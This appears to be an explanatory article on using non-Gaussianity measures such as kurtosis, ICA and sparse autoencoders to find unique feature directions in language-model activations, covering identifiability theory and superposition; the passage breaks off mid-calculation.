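# When non-Gaussianity objectives recover unique and meaningful features inside neural networks

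## What does it mean to look for non-Gaussian directions in a network?

Interpretability research studies what a neural network represents internally and how it arrives at its output. Some interpretability methods start from a concept that the researcher has already named and labelled. Others start from statistics alone. They record the numbers inside a network while it processes a large body of text, then search for directions along which those numbers depart most from the normal, or Gaussian, distribution (the bell curve). Researchers hope that these directions line up with things the network distinguishes, such as a particular word or the format of a citation. Statisticians devised projection pursuit in the 1970s to explore data by eye, and independent component analysis (ICA) grew out of neural-network modelling in the early 1980s. Sparse autoencoders, which apply a related idea to language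 models, became common only in the 2020s.

### Activations, directions and scores

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, that vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present it as a running sum. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their output to what is already there. Writing a(k) and f(k) for the outputs of the two blocks in layer k, the vector after layer ℓ is

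h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + f(1) + … + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ).

This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the network's vector for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, a residual-stream activation has 768 entries, so a million tokens give a cloud of a million points in 768-dimensional space.

A direction is a vector v of length 1 in that space. Projecting an activation h onto v gives a score, the inner product v·h. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has score 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8) and score 0 on the direction (0.8, −0.6).

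Directions matter because of the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that a network represents a property of its input along a fixed direction. If so, the score measures how strongly the property is present, and adding more of the direction changes the network's behaviour accordingly. A property represented in this way is called a feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such directions. They also list counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Their definition of a feature is stricter in that intervening on the feature must change the network's behaviour. A purely statistical search doesn't test this requirement, which is better treated as a separate question.

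Reading off the 768 coordinates one at a time may miss features in the residual stream. In the hidden part of a feedforward block, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the coordinate axes a special status. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, so a feature there may lie along any direction. There are infinitely many directions, so the researcher needs a criterion for choosing among them.

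### Variance, whitening and kurtosis

The oldest criterion is variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Principal component analysis picks the direction with the largest variance, then the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Variance measures how widely the scores spread, but not the shape of their distribution.

To study shape alone, one first removes the differences in spread. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates after which every direction has variance 1 and no two perpendicular directions have correlated scores. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Σ = E D Eᵀ its decomposition into principal axes E and variances D, then the whitened activation is

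z = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (h − μ),

where μ is the mean activation. In words: rotate to the principal axes, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, rotate back. After this step variance can no longer rank directions, because they all tie. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, a standard tutorial, put the gain in terms of unknowns. An arbitrary change of basis in n dimensions has n² free parameters, a rotation only n(n − 1)/2. For n = 768 that is 589,824 against 294,528, so whitening settles about half of the problem and leaves a rotation to find.

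The most common measure of shape is excess kurtosis. For scores s with mean m it is

κ = E[(s − m)⁴] / (E[(s − m)²])² − 3,

where E stands for the average over tokens. Rescaling the scores does not change it. The 3 is there because a Gaussian has a ratio of exactly 3, so its excess kurtosis is zero. A uniform distribution has −1.2, and scores that sit in two tight clusters of equal size have −2. The Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, has 3.

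Rare features produce much larger values. Suppose a source, meaning a hidden variable that helped to generate the activations, is zero except with probability p, and that when it is active its value comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². Its second moment is pσ², because only the active fraction contributes. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is 3σ⁴, so the source's fourth moment is 3pσ⁴. Dividing one by the square of the other gives

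κ = 3pσ⁴ / (p²σ⁴) − 3 = 3/p − 3.

A source that is always active is an ordinary Gaussian, so its excess kurtosis is 0. The excess kurtosis rises to 3 at p = 0.5, 27 at p = 0.1, and 297 at p = 0.01. It does not depend on the strength σ, so a weak source is as non-Gaussian as an equally rare strong one, provided that the chosen direction aligns exactly with the source and nothing else contributes to the score.

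Language models contain directions with values of this size. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, ran ICA on GPT-2 Small and two newer models and found a component (a direction returned by the algorithm) that responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. In two test sentences, its score on "after" was about −22.5, and it changed to −1.0 and +1.5 when they replaced the word with "when" or "through". (The sign is arbitrary, since a direction and its opposite carry the same information.) The same excess kurtosis can come from quite different rates of activity, depending on how the active values are distributed. Under the formula above, 298 corresponds to activity on one token in a hundred, but scores with variance 1 that reach 22.5 at one position in 850 and stay small elsewhere also have an excess kurtosis of about 298.

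### Why most directions look Gaussian

Directions picked at random do not often have an excess kurtosis of 298, and a theorem explains why. In *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian if the data points, in q dimensions, meet two conditions. Almost all points must have nearly equal lengths, meaning that their squared length divided by q is close to one common value. Almost all pairs must also be nearly perpendicular, meaning that their inner product divided by q is close to zero. Under these conditions, the share of directions along which the scores look Gaussian tends to one as the dimension and the number of points grow.

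The mechanism is easiest to see when the data are fixed and the direction is random. In high dimensions, each point's score is nearly Gaussian across random directions, with a variance set by the point's length. If all the points have the same length, their scores all come from the same Gaussian. If the points are also perpendicular to one another, their scores behave like independent draws, so the scores of many points along a single direction form a bell curve. The data themselves need not be Gaussian and may consist of clusters or rare discrete events.

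Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also showed that when the lengths vary, most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with a common centre and different variances. In one of their examples, which resembles a sparse code, every coordinate is independently either zero or a fixed large value, and λ coordinates are active on average. Along most directions the limiting distribution is a Gaussian whose variance follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and a short calculation gives an excess kurtosis of 3/λ. This is 3 when one coordinate is active on average but only 0.03 when a hundred are, so random directions no longer reveal the sparse structure.

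Whitening satisfies the second condition, so only the lengths remain to be checked. If two points are drawn independently from a centred, whitened distribution in q dimensions, their inner product divided by q has a standard deviation of 1/√q, which is 0.036 for q = 768. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) later gave versions of the theorem for a fixed number of points in a fixed dimension, as in any real dataset.

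Dümbgen and Zerial call this result a negative one, a warning against believing that a data set is Gaussian because several projections of it look Gaussian. One should expect to see a bell curve almost regardless of the data, so it carries little information. A projection that is clearly not a bell curve is exceptional and may point to structure. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) also gives an argument from information theory: among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, which makes it the hardest to compress and in that sense the least structured.

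Measurements on language models agree with the theorem. Liu and Han projected a million activations per layer onto 32,768 random directions and found excess kurtosis close to zero in all three of their models. They had first divided each activation by its length (row normalisation), which nearly enforces the equal-length condition, so the low kurtosis is close to what the theorem predicts. Directions from sparse autoencoders had higher kurtosis, and those from ICA had the highest. ICA maximises non-Gaussianity, so its result mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The sparse autoencoder result is better evidence of a link between features and non-Gaussianity, because their training does not directly optimise kurtosis.

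### Projection pursuit, ICA and sparse autoencoders

Projection pursuit searches for single directions whose scores look interesting. The researcher chooses an index of interestingness, usually a measure of non-Gaussianity, and maximises it over all directions v. The method assumes nothing about how the data were generated. A textbook example has two clusters of points side by side, each stretched vertically. The scores vary most along the vertical axis, but they form a single bell curve there. The most non-Gaussian direction is horizontal, because the two clusters separate along it.

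ICA adds a model, which assumes that the data are a linear mixture x = As of statistically independent sources s, with an unknown square mixing matrix A. It is used to estimate both s and A. After whitening, the algorithm searches for perpendicular directions that are jointly as non-Gaussian as possible, using a measure of non-Gaussianity called the contrast. Kurtosis can serve as the contrast, but Hyvärinen and Oja advise against relying on it because a few extreme observations can determine its value. Liu and Han use a common substitute, the average of log cosh(s). The function log cosh(s) grows far more slowly than s⁴, and the further its average lies from the value for a Gaussian, the more non-Gaussian the scores are. FastICA, the most widely used algorithm, maximises such a contrast by repeating a simple update until the directions stop changing. If the model holds and at most one source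 is Gaussian, the directions recover the sources. If the model does not hold, the algorithm still returns directions, but they are only the result of a projection pursuit.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary directions to give a reconstruction ĥ. In the basic version, training minimises the average of

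‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and λ (unrelated to the λ of the Poisson example) sets the price of using them. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Standard ICA cannot return more components than dimensions. The larger dictionary suits the widely held view, itself unproven, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

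Sparsity and high kurtosis often go together, but neither implies the other. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that in general one can equate sparseness with positive excess kurtosis, which is reasonable for distributions with a peak at zero and heavy tails. But consider a variable that is zero two-thirds of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its second and fourth moments are both 1/3, so the fourth moment divided by the square of the second is exactly 3, and its excess kurtosis is zero even though it is usually inactive. A Laplace variable has positive excess kurtosis but is almost never exactly zero. Non-Gaussianity is broader than both properties, since the two tight clusters with an excess kurtosis of −2 are strongly non-Gaussian but not sparse. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) lists detecting two-peaked distributions among the established uses of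 kurtosis.

The two notions also differ in that kurtosis describes one direction across many tokens, while the SAE penalty measures how much of the dictionary a single token uses. If the same ten entries out of a thousand were active on every token, each token would have a sparse code, but none of the ten would be rarely active.

### Unique, recurring, used

When a search of this kind returns a direction, its top-scoring tokens may all have something obvious in common. Saying that the search has found one of the network's features still combines three claims that need different evidence.

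One claim is that the direction is unique, or identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines it up to changes of sign, scale and order. This has to be proved from stated assumptions. In whitened Gaussian data, no direction can be identified, because every direction has the same distribution of scores.

The claim that the direction recurs is empirical. It means that the search finds the direction again from a different random starting point, on a fresh sample of text, or in a second network trained in the same way. Recurrence does not establish that the direction is unique, because an algorithm with a fixed starting point will return the same direction every time even from pure noise, and a single coordinate with abnormally large values can attract every run. A unique direction may also fail to recur, because a maximum that exists in the full distribution may be lost in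 a small sample or missed by the optimiser.

To test whether the network uses the direction, we have to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes as we would expect if it represented the supposed feature. A direction can be identifiable and recur in every run even if later layers don't use it. A direction that is useful for controlling a model also need not be the only one that would work. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from declining a request. The model may also represent refusal in other structures that have the same causal role and that nobody has yet identified.

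## Why can non-Gaussianity single out directions that variance cannot?

To prove that a direction is unique, one needs a model of how the activations came about. The simplest model that allows such a proof is the ICA model from the introduction. For a centred activation x with n entries and n independent sources, it is

x = As = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ.

Here a₁, …, aₙ are the columns of a square, invertible mixing matrix A, and source i contributes the vector sᵢaᵢ to the activation.

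The activations x do not fully determine A and s. Doubling a column of A and halving its source leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or reordering the sources along with their columns. By convention, every source has mean 0 and variance 1, which fixes the scale but leaves at least the sign and order undetermined.

### What variance leaves open

The covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. If Q is any rotation (reflections included), then (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ, so A and AQ produce the same variances and correlations. No method that uses only these can distinguish A from AQ.

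Suppose two sources in two dimensions have columns a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Principal component analysis finds a unique pair of axes, with the largest variance, 1.6, along (2, 1)/√5 and the smallest, 0.4, along (1, −2)/√5. The scores on these axes are proportional to s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, so each principal component mixes the two sources in equal parts. Because principal axes are always perpendicular, they cannot align with both a₁ and a₂, which are not perpendicular.

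Whitening turns the two columns into (0.949, −0.316) and (0.316, 0.949), which are perpendicular and of length 1. The same happens in any number of dimensions. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) explains that the mixing matrix of whitened data is orthogonal. This matrix is the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined, and variance cannot determine it.

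If the sources are Gaussian, no other statistic can single out their directions either. The joint density of n independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the length of s, so rotation doesn't change it. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that this is the old problem of factor rotation in factor analysis, where Gaussian factors fit the data equally well after any rotation.

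Non-Gaussian sources do not have this symmetry. If s₁ and s₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, rotating them by 45 degrees gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These new variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1, just like the original ones, so variance cannot distinguish the two pairs. But the new variables are strongly dependent, because whenever one is non-zero the other is zero.

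### Comon's theorem

In 1994 the signal-processing researcher Pierre Comon proved that this always happens, apart from the Gaussian exception. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives the theorem with a full proof. Suppose that the same x has two descriptions, x = As and x = Bt. Both matrices are square and invertible, the entries of s are mutually independent and none of them is constant, and the same is true of t. Suppose also that at most one entry of s is Gaussian. Then

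B = APΛ and s = PΛt,

where P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which only rescales. If all sources have mean 0 and variance 1, the entries of Λ are +1 or −1. The sources and the columns of the mixing matrix are then unique up to sign and order.

Only one of the two descriptions has to meet the condition on Gaussian sources, since the other then meets it automatically. The theorem does not involve kurtosis, and the sources do not need a finite fourth moment. It does not establish whether real activations have such a description, which is doubtful if features depend on one another.

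The proof uses a result that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in the early 1950s. As *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) states it, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. After the data are whitened, we can write t = Qs, where Q is orthogonal. If some column j of Q has two non-zero entries, then sⱼ appears in two entries of t. Those entries are independent by assumption, so sⱼ must be Gaussian.

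An orthogonal matrix cannot have exactly one column with more than one non-zero entry. If each of the other n − 1 columns had a single non-zero entry, they would lie along different coordinate axes, and the last column, being perpendicular to them all, would have to lie along the remaining axis. So unless Q only reorders the sources and flips signs, at least two sources are Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption. The argument uses the independence of only two entries of t at a time, so, as Garrote-López and Stephenson note, it is enough to make the recovered components pairwise independent.

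For two sources rotated by 45 degrees one can see directly why the Gaussian is special. Let the sources have smooth densities p₁ and p₂, and let y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The logarithm of the joint density of y₁ and y₂ is

log p₁((y₁ + y₂)/√2) + log p₂((y₁ − y₂)/√2).

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, this is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so differentiating once by each variable gives zero. Carrying this out on the expression above gives

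(log p₁)″(s₁) = (log p₂)″(s₂) for all s₁ and s₂.

The left side depends only on s₁ and the right side only on s₂, so both are constant. A density whose logarithm has a constant second derivative is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues extend this argument to n sources and add that it also works with characteristic functions (the Fourier transforms of the distributions) in place of densities. This matters here because a source that is exactly zero on most tokens has no smooth density.

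When several sources are Gaussian, each non-Gaussian source still has a unique direction, but the Gaussian ones can be rotated freely among themselves. If 300 of 768 sources were non-Gaussian, the data would determine those 300 directions and the 468-dimensional subspace that belongs to the rest, but not the 109,278 angles that describe a rotation within that subspace. An ICA program asked for 768 components would still return 468 directions from the subspace, but they would carry no information about the sources. A single Gaussian source can still be identified because only one direction is left for it. Forré also proves that the columns of the non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable when Gaussian noise of any covariance is added to x, although the noise prevents exact recovery of the sources' values.

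### The kurtosis landscape

Comon's theorem guarantees that there is one right answer, and kurtosis gives a way to search for it. In whitened data, the score along any direction of length 1 is a weighted sum w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ whose squared weights add up to 1. Let kᵢ be the excess kurtosis of source i. For two sources,

E[(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)⁴] = w₁⁴E[s₁⁴] + 6w₁²w₂² + w₂⁴E[s₂⁴].

The terms with odd powers vanish because the sources are independent and have mean zero. To get the excess kurtosis, subtract 3, which equals 3(w₁² + w₂²)² = 3w₁⁴ + 6w₁²w₂² + 3w₂⁴. The cross terms cancel. The same holds for n sources, so the excess kurtosis of the score is

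κ(w) = w₁⁴k₁ + w₂⁴k₂ + … + wₙ⁴kₙ.

A source that is active on 1% of tokens with Gaussian strength has an excess kurtosis of 297. With two such sources, a direction 10 degrees away from one of them has an excess kurtosis of 279.6, one 20 degrees away has 235.6, and the 45-degree mixture has 148.5. Both principal components in the earlier example are 45-degree mixtures. Mixing more sources lowers the value further. With 768 sources, an equal mixture of ten has 29.7, an equal mixture of all of them has 0.39, and a random direction has 1.16 on average.

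If all the kᵢ are positive, the sources are the only local maxima of κ. The share of source i in the mixture is uᵢ = wᵢ², the shares add up to 1, and κ is the sum of kᵢuᵢ². If a direction mixes sources i and j, we can move some share from one to the other while the rest stay fixed. Along that line κ is an upward-opening parabola, so a small step one way or the other increases it, and the mixture is not a local maximum. Moving a small share ε from a pure source i to other sources changes κ by about −2εkᵢ, so every source is a local maximum, however small its kᵢ.

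But local maxima can be very unequal. Let k₁ = 297 and k₂ = 3. Moving away from the second source, κ falls from 3 to 2.97 at an angle of 5.7 degrees, then climbs to 297. An uphill search finds the weaker source only if it starts within 5.7 degrees of it. Algorithms avoid this problem by finding the stronger source first, then searching only at right angles to it, which excludes the stronger source from the search.

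Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that the common intuition that sums of independent variables are closer to Gaussian than their parts strictly holds only when the parts have the same distribution. In this example, the equal mixture has an excess kurtosis of 75, far above the weaker source's 3, but it still isn't a maximum.

Sources with negative kᵢ can be found as minima, or by maximising the absolute value. Forré proves that the largest absolute value over all directions occurs only at the source or sources with the largest |kᵢ|. *Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast* (2010) calls the absence of false peaks one of the main attractions of kurtosis, but that property holds only for unlimited, noise-free data that fit the model.

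### Zero kurtosis and the choice of contrast

Kurtosis needs more from the sources than Comon's theorem does. Consider a feature that is simply on or off, and on for a fraction p of tokens. Its excess kurtosis is

κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6,

which is 95 at p = 0.01 and 5.1 at p = 0.1. It reaches zero at p = 0.211 and −2 at p = 0.5. A feature that is on for about 21% of tokens thus has the kurtosis of a Gaussian, although it takes only two values. One source of this kind can still be found as the direction left over after the others. With two of them, every mixture of the pair also has zero excess kurtosis and the landscape is flat, even though the two sources are identifiable.

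Skewness, the average third power of a standardised variable, helps in this case because the on–off feature has a skewness of 1.41. Virta, Nordhausen and Oja (2015), in *Joint Use of Third and Fourth Cumulants in Independent Component Analysis*, combined squared skewness and squared kurtosis and found the combination a safe choice in most of the models they compared. *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) adds that this combination can still estimate a source with zero skewness or zero excess kurtosis, but not one with both. The symmetric variable from the introduction, which is zero two-thirds of the time and otherwise +1 or −1, has both, and Forré uses it to show why identifiability theorems have to be stated in terms of non-Gaussianity itself.

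Other contrasts weigh the shape of the distribution differently. *A study of the fixed points and spurious solutions of the FastICA algorithm* (2014) lists s⁴/4, −exp(−s²/2) and log cosh(s) as the popular choices. A short expansion shows how any smooth, even contrast G behaves near a source. Let g be the derivative of G, and turn the direction away from the source s by a small angle ε, towards another source. The average of G then changes by about

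½ε²(E[g′(s)] − E[s g(s)]).

The source is a local maximum if E[s g(s)] is larger than E[g′(s)], and a local minimum if it is smaller. For G = s⁴/4, the difference E[s g(s)] − E[g′(s)] is E[s⁴] − 3, which is again the excess kurtosis. For a Gaussian source the two terms are equal for every G, so changing G does not remove the Gaussian exception. For log cosh and the symmetric three-valued variable, scaled to variance 1, E[s g(s)] is 0.54 and E[g′(s)] is 0.71. The variable is therefore a clear local minimum, so log cosh can pick out a source that neither skewness nor kurtosis can detect.

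The L1 norm, the average absolute value, links ICA to the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the three measures for four kinds of score, all with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Measure | Gaussian | Source active on 1% of tokens | Equal mixture of two such sources | On–off feature, on for 21.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 297 | 148.5 | 0 |
| Average of log cosh | 0.375 | 0.073 | 0.100 | 0.367 |
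| Average absolute value | 0.798 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.816 |

Maximising kurtosis, minimising average log-cosh and minimising the L1 norm (average absolute value) all favour rare sources. The three objectives disagree on the common on–off feature, because its average log-cosh is barely below the Gaussian value and its average absolute value is slightly above. A search that minimises the L1 norm would therefore move away from this feature.

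Log-cosh can also fail for some distributions. Forré constructs a source that is almost always +1 or −1 but is +100 or −100 once in 200,000 draws, which gives it an excess kurtosis of about 451. When two sources are of this kind, a standard likelihood-based ICA algorithm that uses the derivative of log-cosh, in the setting recommended for high-kurtosis sources, is unstable at the correct solution. *Nonparametric Evaluation of Noisy ICA Solutions* (2024) also reports that the log-cosh contrast in FastICA tends to return false solutions for some distributions.

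Even a perfectly chosen contrast may not be enough to recover the sources. In another of Forré's examples, two sources each have three clusters of values, and the algorithm uses their exact density. The sources are unique by Comon's theorem, but the 45-degree mixture is a stable fixed point, so a search that starts nearby will settle there instead.

### What has been proved for complete dictionaries

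Research on dictionary learning found the same landscape by studying sparsity. A complete dictionary has as many directions as the space has dimensions, so it corresponds to the square matrix A, and preprocessing similar to whitening makes it orthogonal. In the standard test model, the coefficients are independent rare sources like those above. Each is active with probability θ, and its value when active is drawn from a standard Gaussian.

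Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ4-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, look for the orthogonal matrix that makes the sum of the fourth powers of all coefficients as large as possible. Let g be the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of the estimated matrix multiplied by the true dictionary. For N samples, they show that the expected value of their objective is

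3Nθ[(1 − θ)g + θn].

Summing the kurtosis landscape over n perpendicular directions gives g. It lies between 1 and n, and reaches n only when the estimate matches the true dictionary up to sign and order.

Their main theorem shows that if the number of samples N is at least of the order of θn² ln n/ε², then with probability at least 1 − 1/N the matrix that globally maximizes the objective is close to the true dictionary, with an average squared error per direction proportional to ε. An algorithm still has to find that matrix. Their algorithm repeatedly cubes every coefficient, correlates the result with the data and takes the nearest orthogonal matrix. They prove that it converges very fast once it is close to a solution, and that it converges from other starting points when n = 2. They conjecture the same for larger n, based on extensive simulations.

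Shen, Xue and colleagues (2020), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓp-norm Maximization*, prove that the global maximum is also close to the truth for the other whole-number powers above 2, even with Gaussian noise. The third power of the absolute value needs the fewest samples, both in their bounds and in their experiments. They prove that their algorithm converges when it looks for one direction at a time with unlimited data. They describe it as an open problem whether the fourth-power objective has any false local maxima over whole orthogonal matrices. The argument with shares doesn't settle this, because the n directions have to stay perpendicular, so their shares cannot vary freely.

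L1 minimisation has stronger guarantees for the search itself, but it takes more computation. Zhai and colleagues summarise the earlier results. Spielman and colleagues proved in 2012 that a complete dictionary can be recovered when each sample uses at most on the order of √n directions, which is about 28 for n = 768. In 2015 Sun and colleagues raised this limit to a constant fraction of n, with a method that minimises the L1 norm over directions of length 1 and provably escapes saddle points. Bai and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simpler descent method from a random start also works. All of these methods find one direction at a time, so they have to be repeated n times.

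None of this applies directly to the sparse autoencoders used on language models, because their dictionaries are usually overcomplete and their reconstructions are inexact. Nobody knows whether the coefficients of real features are independent, either.

### Reading and writing directions

So far, "the direction of a source" has referred to two different directions, which coincide only in whitened data. The column aᵢ is the direction that writes source i, meaning that the activation moves by aᵢ when sᵢ rises by 1. Row i of the inverse matrix W = A⁻¹ is the direction that reads source i, since s = Wx recovers the source values from the activation.

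In the two-dimensional example, the first source is written along (1, 0). The first row of W is (1, −0.75), which normalizes to the reading direction (0.8, −0.6), 37 degrees from the writing direction. The reading direction is perpendicular to a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so the second source does not affect the reading. Projecting the activation onto the writing direction instead gives s₁ + 0.6s₂, which mixes in the second source.

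In whitened coordinates the mixing matrix is orthogonal, so its inverse is its transpose and each source's reading and writing directions coincide. In the original coordinates, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and wᵢ is row i of W written as a column, then aᵢ = Σwᵢ, which equals the average of sᵢx over tokens. A researcher who knows a source's reading direction can therefore find its writing direction by multiplying each activation vector by the source's value and averaging the results.

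The distinction corresponds to the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder, and it determines how to test a component on a network. Adding (1, 0) to an activation in the example raises s₁ by 1 and leaves s₂ unchanged. Adding the reading direction (0.8, −0.6) raises s₁ by 1.25 but also lowers s₂ by 0.75, so a change in the network's output could come from either source.

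## What if the network has more features than dimensions?

Comon's theorem assumes as many sources as dimensions, but a language model may have more features than its activations have dimensions. The 768 numbers in a GPT-2 Small activation have to carry information about a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as well as grammar, topic and anything else that helps predict the next token.

### Superposition

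*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Earlier work had suggested the idea, and Elhage and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained to pass many features through a narrow layer. A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. A reading along one feature's direction then also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is active on the same token, which researchers call interference.

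Interference does little harm if features are rarely active. For example, a network can store two non-negative features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives f₁ from h and f₂ from −h. Both values are exact unless the two features are active together. If each feature is independently active on 1% of tokens, both are active on one token in ten thousand.

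A linear reader can only rescale h and add a constant. If f₁ and f₂ have equal variance, they contribute equally to the variance of h, so the best linear estimate of either one leaves half of its variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that this half remains however sparse the features are, while the share the ReLU leaves unexplained shrinks to zero as they become sparser. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of simple autoencoders of this kind. The bounds are tight when the features are very sparse.

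None of this shows that language models use superposition. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular features also produce such neurons if their directions do not line up with the neuron axes.

### What remains of ICA

With more features than dimensions, the activation is still x = As, but A now has 768 rows and, say, 7,680 columns, so it has no inverse. Each activation could come from a 6,912-dimensional family of source values, so x alone does not determine s.

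It is possible to say how badly linear reading fails. Let the sources be independent with variance 1, and let Σ = AAᵀ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The best linear estimate of source i explains a fraction

hᵢ = aᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ aᵢ

of its variance. These fractions add up to the trace of Σ⁻¹AAᵀ, which is the number of dimensions. With 7,680 features the average is therefore 768/7,680, or 10%. In the example of f₁ and f₂, two features shared one dimension and got a half each.

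ICA cannot make its scores independent either. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two scores can be independent only if no non-Gaussian source contributes to both. For 768 scores to be mutually independent, each source would have to contribute to only one of them, so the 7,680 columns of A would have to lie on 768 lines. Unless they do, FastICA is only doing projection pursuit.

The data can still determine the columns of A. Eriksson and Koivunen proved in 2004 that if no source is Gaussian, A is identifiable, up to the scale and order of its columns, exactly when no two columns lie on the same line. The theorem holds for any number of sources. Wang and Seigal restate this result in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) and stress that, unlike in the square case, one may recover the mixing matrix but not the sources when there are more sources than dimensions.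 The writing directions of the previous section remain unique, but no linear reading directions isolate the sources.

Counting helps to explain how this is possible. The unknown matrix has 5.9 million entries, and the covariance matrix supplies only 295,296 distinct numbers. Fourth-order cumulants, which extend excess kurtosis to four coordinates at a time, supply about 14.6 billion. For independent sources with excess kurtosis kⱼ and variance 1, the full array of these cumulants is

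k₁a₁⊗⁴ + k₂a₂⊗⁴ + … ,

where a⊗⁴ is the array of all products of four entries of a. Splitting a covariance matrix into one term per source is never unique, because of the rotations. The fourth-order array usually has only one such decomposition, provided that the number of terms is not too large.

Wang and Seigal settled the case of one Gaussian source, which is harmless in a square model but not here. Let s₁ and s₂ follow exponential distributions, let r₁ and r₂ be standard Gaussians, and let all four be independent. In two dimensions, consider

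x = (s₁ + r₁ + r₂, s₂ + 2r₂).

We can write this mixture with a Gaussian source r₁ + r₂ along (1, 1), and s₁ and s₂ − r₁ + r₂ along the two axes. We can also write it with a Gaussian source r₂ along (1, 2), and s₁ + r₁ and s₂ along the axes. The sources are independent in both descriptions; in the first, this is because r₁ + r₂ and r₂ − r₁ are independent. The direction of the Gaussian source is therefore undetermined, because some of the Gaussian noise can be included in the non-Gaussian sources.

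Wang and Seigal prove that, for a typical mixing matrix in n dimensions, this ambiguity cannot arise with up to n(n − 1)/2 sources (294,528 for n = 768) and always arises with more than n(n − 1)/2 + 1. It can affect only the Gaussian column, since the columns of the non-Gaussian sources are unique in any case.

### How much kurtosis survives

These theorems concern the exact distribution of the activations. A search for non-Gaussian directions also requires the features to be noticeably non-Gaussian in the activations, and superposition makes them less so by mixing each feature with others.

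Let 7,680 independent features have variance 1 and excess kurtosis k = 297 each, as when each is active on 1% of tokens with Gaussian strength. Let their directions have length 1 and be spread evenly over 768 dimensions, in the sense that AAᵀ = K·I, where K = 7,680/768 = 10 is the overcompleteness. (Such a dictionary is a unit-norm tight frame.) The score along a unit vector v is the sum of the terms (v·aᵢ)sᵢ, and its variance is K for every v. Whitening divides it by √K, so each source enters with weight (v·aᵢ)/√K. The previous section's formula for the excess kurtosis of a mixture then gives

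κ(v) = (k/K²) · [(v·a₁)⁴ + (v·a₂)⁴ + …].

Along a feature's own direction, v = a₁, the first bracketed term is 1 and contributes 297/100 = 2.97. The squared overlaps of all features with v sum to K = 10, which leaves 9 for the other 7,679 features, or 0.00117 each on average. If these overlaps follow a Gaussian distribution, their average fourth power is three times the square of 0.00117, and the other features together add 0.09, for a total of about 3.1.

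For a random direction, the average of (v·aᵢ)⁴ is 3/(768 × 770). Multiplying this by 7,680, the number of features, and by 2.97 gives 0.12. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of features.

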